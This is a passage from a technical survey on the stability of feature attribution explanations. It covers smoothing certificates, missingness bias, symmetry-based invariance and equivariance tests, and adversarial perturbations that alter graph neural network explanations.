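Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ between 0.5 and 1, can raise the stability rate. In their theory, the classifier's output is a sum of contributions from sets of visible features. For the film line, the probability of a negative label starts at 0.50 for a blank text. "Routine" adds 0.40, "pleasing" subtracts 0.30, and having both visible adds 0.20, for a total of 0.80. Smoothing multiplies each contribution by λ once for each word in the set, because all the words must remain visible after random masking. At λ = 0.8, the three contributions become 0.32, −0.24 and 0.13.

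They use this to show that if their lower bound on the original classifier's rate is 1 − Q, their lower bound on the smoothed classifier's rate is 1 − λQ. With Q = 0.10 and λ = 0.8, the bound rises from 0.90 to 0.92. The proof omits combinations of kept and newly revealed words, such as the 0.20 for "routine" and "pleasing" together. Including them increases Q but does not change the factor λ.

A more serious problem is that the bound treats the margin (how far the output can move before the label changes) as fixed, but smoothing shrinks the margin too. With "routine" visible, the margin falls from 0.40 to 0.32, the same factor of 0.8 by which the single-word contributions shrink. If words affected the output only separately and a blank text were neutral, smoothing would change no labels, and the stability rate would stay the same. Any actual gain has to come from something else, such as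 combinations of words, whose effects shrink faster.

In the experiments, the gains were clearest for the ResNets, and larger for RoBERTa than for the vision transformer. The explanations were random selections of 25% of the features, so these results concern the classifiers rather than any attribution method. The draft notes that more smoothing did not always bring more stability. It also gives the accuracy of two smoothed classifiers:

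| λ | Vision transformer, ImageNet | RoBERTa, emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 0.893 | 0.834 |
| 0.5 | 0.809 | 0.727 |
| 0.25 | 0.663 | 0.398 |

Even λ = 0.5, which Jin and colleagues consider mild, increases the number of errors by 79% for the vision transformer and 64% for RoBERTa. Of the two settings, only λ = 0.25 allows a useful worst-case certificate, and at that setting RoBERTa is right about 40% of the time on a four-class task.

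### Blanks the model has not learned to read

Yin and colleagues' objection to removal tests also applies here, because a prediction from a text with three quarters of its words blanked out may reflect the blanks as much as the visible words. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give an example from a brain scan in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A vision transformer correctly predicted a tumour from the full image, but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible. Across many masked scans, the predictions shifted towards "healthy".

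Such a shift can distort the stability rate in either direction. If some combinations of blanks push the classifier towards "healthy", an explanation that correctly leads to "tumour" may look fragile, and one that wrongly leads to "healthy" may look stable.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the shift without retraining the classifier. They learn a linear adjustment of its logits that brings predictions on masked inputs closer to those on the full inputs. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no inferior local optima. They tested the method on medical images, tables and exam questions. For the questions, they used Llama 3.1 8B and replaced each hidden word with a placeholder. The correction reduced the shift, and on the brain scans it also improved LIME and SHAP explanations, as measured by whether the top-ranked features suffice for the prediction.

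They recommend a separate adjustment for each share of hidden features, because the shift grows as more features are hidden. This could cause a new problem in a stability test: revealing one more feature might move the input from one adjustment to the next, and that move alone could change the label.

### Stable predictions from unstable explanations

Even with a perfect way of hiding words, the guarantee applies only to a single explanation of a single text. Suppose a review contains both "dull" and "tedious", and either word is enough for the model to label it negative, whatever else is visible. An attribution method might select "dull" for the original review and "tedious" after someone replaces a neutral word with a synonym. Both explanations would have a stability rate of 1 at every radius, even though they share no words.

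Guaranteeing that the explanation itself stays the same requires smoothing the explanation method instead of the classifier, as Anani and colleagues do for pixels and *Certified Circuits* does for circuits. For text, random word deletions could replace pixel noise, but the certificate would then depend on the number of changed words, regardless of their meaning.

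## Symmetries in place of small distances for images, time series and graphs

Distance can also be a poor guide to similarity for data other than text. For example, suppose a 28 by 28 picture shows vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and alternately black (0) and white (1). Shifting the picture one pixel to the right, with the last column wrapping round to the left edge, changes every pixel by 1. The Euclidean distance between the two pictures is 28, the largest possible for pictures of this size, although both show the same stripes. An attack that changes each pixel by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 would move the picture a Euclidean distance of less than 0.9.

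Graphs have a similar problem. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them, such as atoms and their chemical bonds, and computers often store it as a table with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge. If the atoms in a chain of three are numbered 1, 2 and 3 from end to end, the table has ones at the pairs 1–2 and 2–3. Swapping the numbers of the first two atoms moves the ones to 1–2 and 1–3, even though the molecule is the same.

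### Explanations that stay put or move with the input

*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) replaces the small radius with a group of symmetries, which are reversible transformations that preserve the information in the input. A group contains the inverse of each member and every combination of members. A model F is invariant if F(gx) = F(x) for every input x and every symmetry g in the group.

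What an explanation of such a model should do depends on its form:

- Invariance, e(gx) = e(x), is the right demand for explanations that list influential training examples or the concepts present in the input. A shifted heartbeat recording should have the same list.
- Equivariance, e(gx) = g·e(x), is the right demand for feature attributions. If the heartbeat moves ten steps to the right, its scores should move ten steps too.

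The equivariance score is the average cosine similarity between the two sides over the whole group:

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) · Σ cos(e(gx), g·e(x)), summed over all g in G

The invariance score uses e(x) in place of g·e(x). A score of 1 is perfect.

Most stability criteria face the objection that an explanation may have changed because the model's behaviour did. This objection does not apply when the model is invariant to a symmetry g. Such a model gives x and gx the same score, and their scores stay equal if a feature of x and the corresponding feature of gx are blanked out. If the attribution does not transform in the same way as the input, a change in the model's behaviour therefore cannot be the reason.

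A model multiplies each value in the series (0, 1, 3, 2) by the next one, treating the first value as the one after the last, and adds the products. The score is 0 + 3 + 6 + 0 = 9, and it stays at 9 however far the series shifts. The table shows occlusion scores with two baselines, which supply the replacement for each value. The last column compares the scores for the uneven baseline with the correctly shifted ones.

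| Shift | Series | Scores, baseline (0, 0, 0, 0) | Scores, baseline (0, 0, 0, 2) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, 3, 2) | (0, 3, 9, 6) | (0, 3, 9, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 0, 1, 3) | (6, 0, 3, 9) | (6, 0, 3, 3) | 0.52 |
| 2 | (3, 2, 0, 1) | (9, 6, 0, 3) | (9, 6, 0, −3) | 0.68 |
| 3 | (1, 3, 2, 0) | (3, 9, 6, 0) | (3, 9, 6, −6) | 0.75 |

With the baseline of zeros, the scores move with the series and the equivariance score is 1. The local Lipschitz ratio for a one-step shift is 3.0, because it compares the scores position by position and counts their correct movement as a change. With the uneven baseline, the equivariance score is 0.73, or 0.65 excluding the zero-step shift, which compares an explanation with itself.

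Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that occlusion is equivariant if the symmetry leaves the baseline unchanged and only rearranges the features. For example, removing a value from a time series and then shifting the series gives the same result as shifting it first and removing the value from its new place. Shifting doesn't change the model's output, so the value keeps its occlusion score. The same two conditions apply to integrated gradients. The plain gradient has no baseline and is equivariant under shifts, rotations and reflections.

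*Spectral Integrated Gradients*, a variant that follows a different path from baseline to input, avoids the condition on the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves that the method is equivariant under quarter-turns and reflections if the baseline moves with the image. In the example, the uneven baseline would shift by one step to (2, 0, 0, 0), and occlusion would correctly give (0, 0, 3, 9). But someone who receives only the shifted series does not know how far to move the baseline.

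### Which explanations met the demand

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested 12 explanation methods on seven datasets:

| Data | Symmetry |
|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings of 187 time steps | shifts in time, wrapping round |
| Molecules | renumbering the atoms |
| Objects as clouds of 1,000 points | reordering the points |
| IMDb film reviews | reordering the words |
| Clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) | horizontal and vertical shifts |
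| Photographs (CIFAR-100 and STL-10) | rotations and reflections |

Exact symmetries took some care to arrange even for images. The clothing pictures needed a black border so that shifting them would not cut anything off. The tests on photographs used only quarter-turns and reflections, because rotating a pixel grid by 45 degrees creates artefacts.

All the models except those for photographs were exactly invariant. For these invariant models, two feature attribution methods gave attributions that did not reliably move with the input: Gradient SHAP, which uses random baselines, and feature permutation, which fills in values from other examples. In five published failures of Gradient SHAP on clothing pictures, the similarity was only 0.06 to 0.21. Both methods draw random samples, so part of the failure may be variation between runs.

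Methods that find influential training examples through the model's loss were consistently invariant, because the loss depends on the input only through the model's output. Methods that compare internal representations and methods that explain predictions with concepts were invariant only when they used a layer that was itself invariant.

An explanation that scored each pixel by its brightness would do perfectly here without reflecting the model at all, just as a constant explanation would under the Lipschitz criteria. So Crabbé and van der Schaar present their scores as one part of an evaluation. On heartbeat data, with a network that was only nearly invariant, the correlation between equivariance and maximum sensitivity ranged from −0.23 for feature ablation to −0.62 for integrated gradients, so neither measure can replace the other.

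### Averaging over the symmetry

When an explanation should be invariant but is not, Crabbé and van der Schaar propose averaging it over the group:

e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ e(gx), summed over all g in G

Applying another symmetry to x only reorders the terms, so the average explanation stays the same. For concept explanations of heartbeat recordings and clothing images, invariance rose steadily with the number of sampled shifts and became perfect when the average included all of them, which takes 187 explanations for one heartbeat. Averaging also changes what the explanation means, because the result is the share of shifted versions in which the method detects a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore prefer methods that are invariant by design, where they exist.

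This formula would make a feature attribution useless. Averaging the four sets of scores for the zero baseline gives 4.5 at every time step, which is invariant but does not identify any time step as important. Each set has to be moved back to its original position before averaging. For the uneven baseline, the average is then (−1.5, 1.5, 7.5, 4.5), which is equivariant and ranks the values in the same order as the zero baseline does. *DAVE* (2026) uses a related average over small spatial transformations to remove artefacts from the attributions of vision transformers.

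### Small changes to graphs

A graph neural network computes each node's representation from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Renumbering the nodes does not change its prediction for a whole graph, so the symmetry criterion applies exactly to renumbering. The criterion does not cover changes to the graph itself, such as a new connection between two users in a social network. For these changes, researchers have returned to comparing explanations within a neighbourhood of similar graphs.

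Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, define stability for the explanation of a single node's label. Their altered inputs have slightly different node features, a few rewired edges, or both, and the definition assumes that the prediction stays the same. For the plain gradient they derive the bound

‖∇F(x′) − ∇F(x)‖ ≤ γ · ‖x′ − x‖

where x contains the node's features and γ is a product of the sizes of the network's weights and its prediction error. The proof holds all the class probabilities fixed, not just the label.

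The bound applies to fewer cases than the definition. If only an edge changes, x′ equals x and the right side is zero, but the gradient can still change because the node has different neighbours. The proof leaves out this effect on the assumption that rewiring is rare. It also assumes smooth softplus units, but the experiments used ReLU networks, whose gradients can jump.

GraphMASK learns which edges the network does not need. Its bound depends on how much the representations of an edge's two nodes change, so it can allow for rewiring. The third bound is for GraphLIME, a relative of LIME that scores node features, and its proof is faulty. The proof requires a matrix describing the noise to be positive definite, but this is shown for only one vector. The condition fails whenever the noise brings two nodes' feature values closer together.

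In the experiments, each explanation kept the top 25% of features or edges. Two random selections of this size differ on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the entries on average. On a network of 30,000 credit card customers, GNNExplainer, which searches for the part of the graph that best preserves the prediction, had an instability of 0.375, so its explanations before and after the change matched no better than chance. The instability was 0.036 for GraphMASK and 0.140 for integrated gradients.

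The changes were not tiny, however. Each feature had a 10% chance of receiving noise with a standard deviation of 1, even in citation networks where a feature is 0 or 1 depending on whether a word is present. The noise therefore again produces values that correspond to no text.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, search for the worst case instead. In their example, a network correctly flags a social media user as malicious because of the user's links to other malicious accounts. An attacker adds links to ordinary users, the label stays the same, and the explanation now points to the ordinary users. The search has four constraints:

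- It may add or remove only a fixed number of edges.
- It must keep every edge in the original explanation.
- The distribution of the number of edges per node must stay nearly the same.
- The model must still predict the correct label.

Finding the best attack is NP-hard, so the search ranks edges by their effect on the explanation method's objective and tries combinations of the top candidates. The explanation distance is the share of the original explanatory edges that drop out of the new explanation. These are the results for online discussion threads, with two changed edges and explanations of ten edges:

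| Explanation method | Random changes | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 33.3% | 48.1% |
| GSAT | 26.8% | 57.4% |
| Gradient-based method | 13.3% | 55.3% |

Differences between runs may explain much of the first row. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) found a Jaccard index of about 0.5 between GNNExplainer's explanations from different runs, also with ten edges each. This means two runs share about 6.7 of their ten edges, so about a third of the explanation changes even when the graph stays the same.

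The gradient-based method gives better evidence because it uses no random sampling. Two added edges could legitimately take two of the ten places, which would account for a 20% change, but the attack changed 55.3%, even though Li and colleagues designed it for other explanation methods. Some of the remaining change may still come from the model, since only the label had to stay the same.

Inputs with similar statistics can also differ in meaning. On molecules, changing two edges replaced up to 70% of an explanation, but adding a bond produces a different molecule, which may be chemically impossible. The constraint on edges per node does not test for this.

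*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) also finds, using an attack with full access to the model, that small changes which preserve the prediction can produce very different explanations. As a defence, *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) divides the graph into parts, combines their explanations by voting, and calculates how many edges an attacker can change while a chosen number of the explanatory edges stay in place. The guarantee has no sampling error, but it applies only to the voted explanation, not to the one the original method produces.

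### Near-symmetries and paraphrase

Many models respect a symmetry only approximately. Suppose the time-series model also adds 0.01 · sin(1000·x₁) to its score. Shifting (0, 1, 3, 2) by one step then changes the score only from 9.00 to 9.01, but the gradient at the first time step falls from 13 to −0.7. Without the extra term, the gradient would be 3 both times.

Crabbé and van der Schaar found the same pattern in real networks. Their photograph classifier stayed almost invariant throughout training while its gradients lost their equivariance. Networks trained on randomly shifted heartbeats and clothing pictures also became almost invariant, but their feature attributions did not shift correctly with the input. Training on transformed copies may therefore be enough to make predictions nearly invariant, but not to make attributions equivariant. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*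 (2026) describes this training as the most common way to encourage approximate symmetry, including in language processing.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) instead changes the training goal to reward an image classifier when its attributions move with the image. This addresses the problem of the model itself relying on different evidence after a transformation, which averaging the explanations cannot correct.

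The IMDb test shows that little of this applies to language. Its classifier was exactly invariant to word order because it only counted words. It would give "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" and "an intermittently routine but mostly pleasing effort" the same score, although the new word order makes the second phrase praise. Crabbé and van der Schaar also list transformers as invariant to reordering, but this is true only if they receive no information about word positions, and language models normally do.

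Paraphrase, by contrast, roughly preserves meaning but is not a symmetry. Symmetries form a group, so any combination of them is also a symmetry. If replacing "routine" with "ordinary", "ordinary" with "common" and "common" with "vulgar" were all symmetries, replacing "routine" with "vulgar" would be one too. Real classifiers also rarely give two paraphrases exactly the same score. Equivariance further requires each attribution score to have a corresponding position in the new text, which many paraphrases do not provide.

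Exchanging two first names throughout a text comes closer to a symmetry, because the exchange is reversible and it is clear where each attribution score should move. But a model may have learned different associations for the two names, so one would have to test whether the model is invariant to the exchange before attributing a change in the scores to the explanation method.
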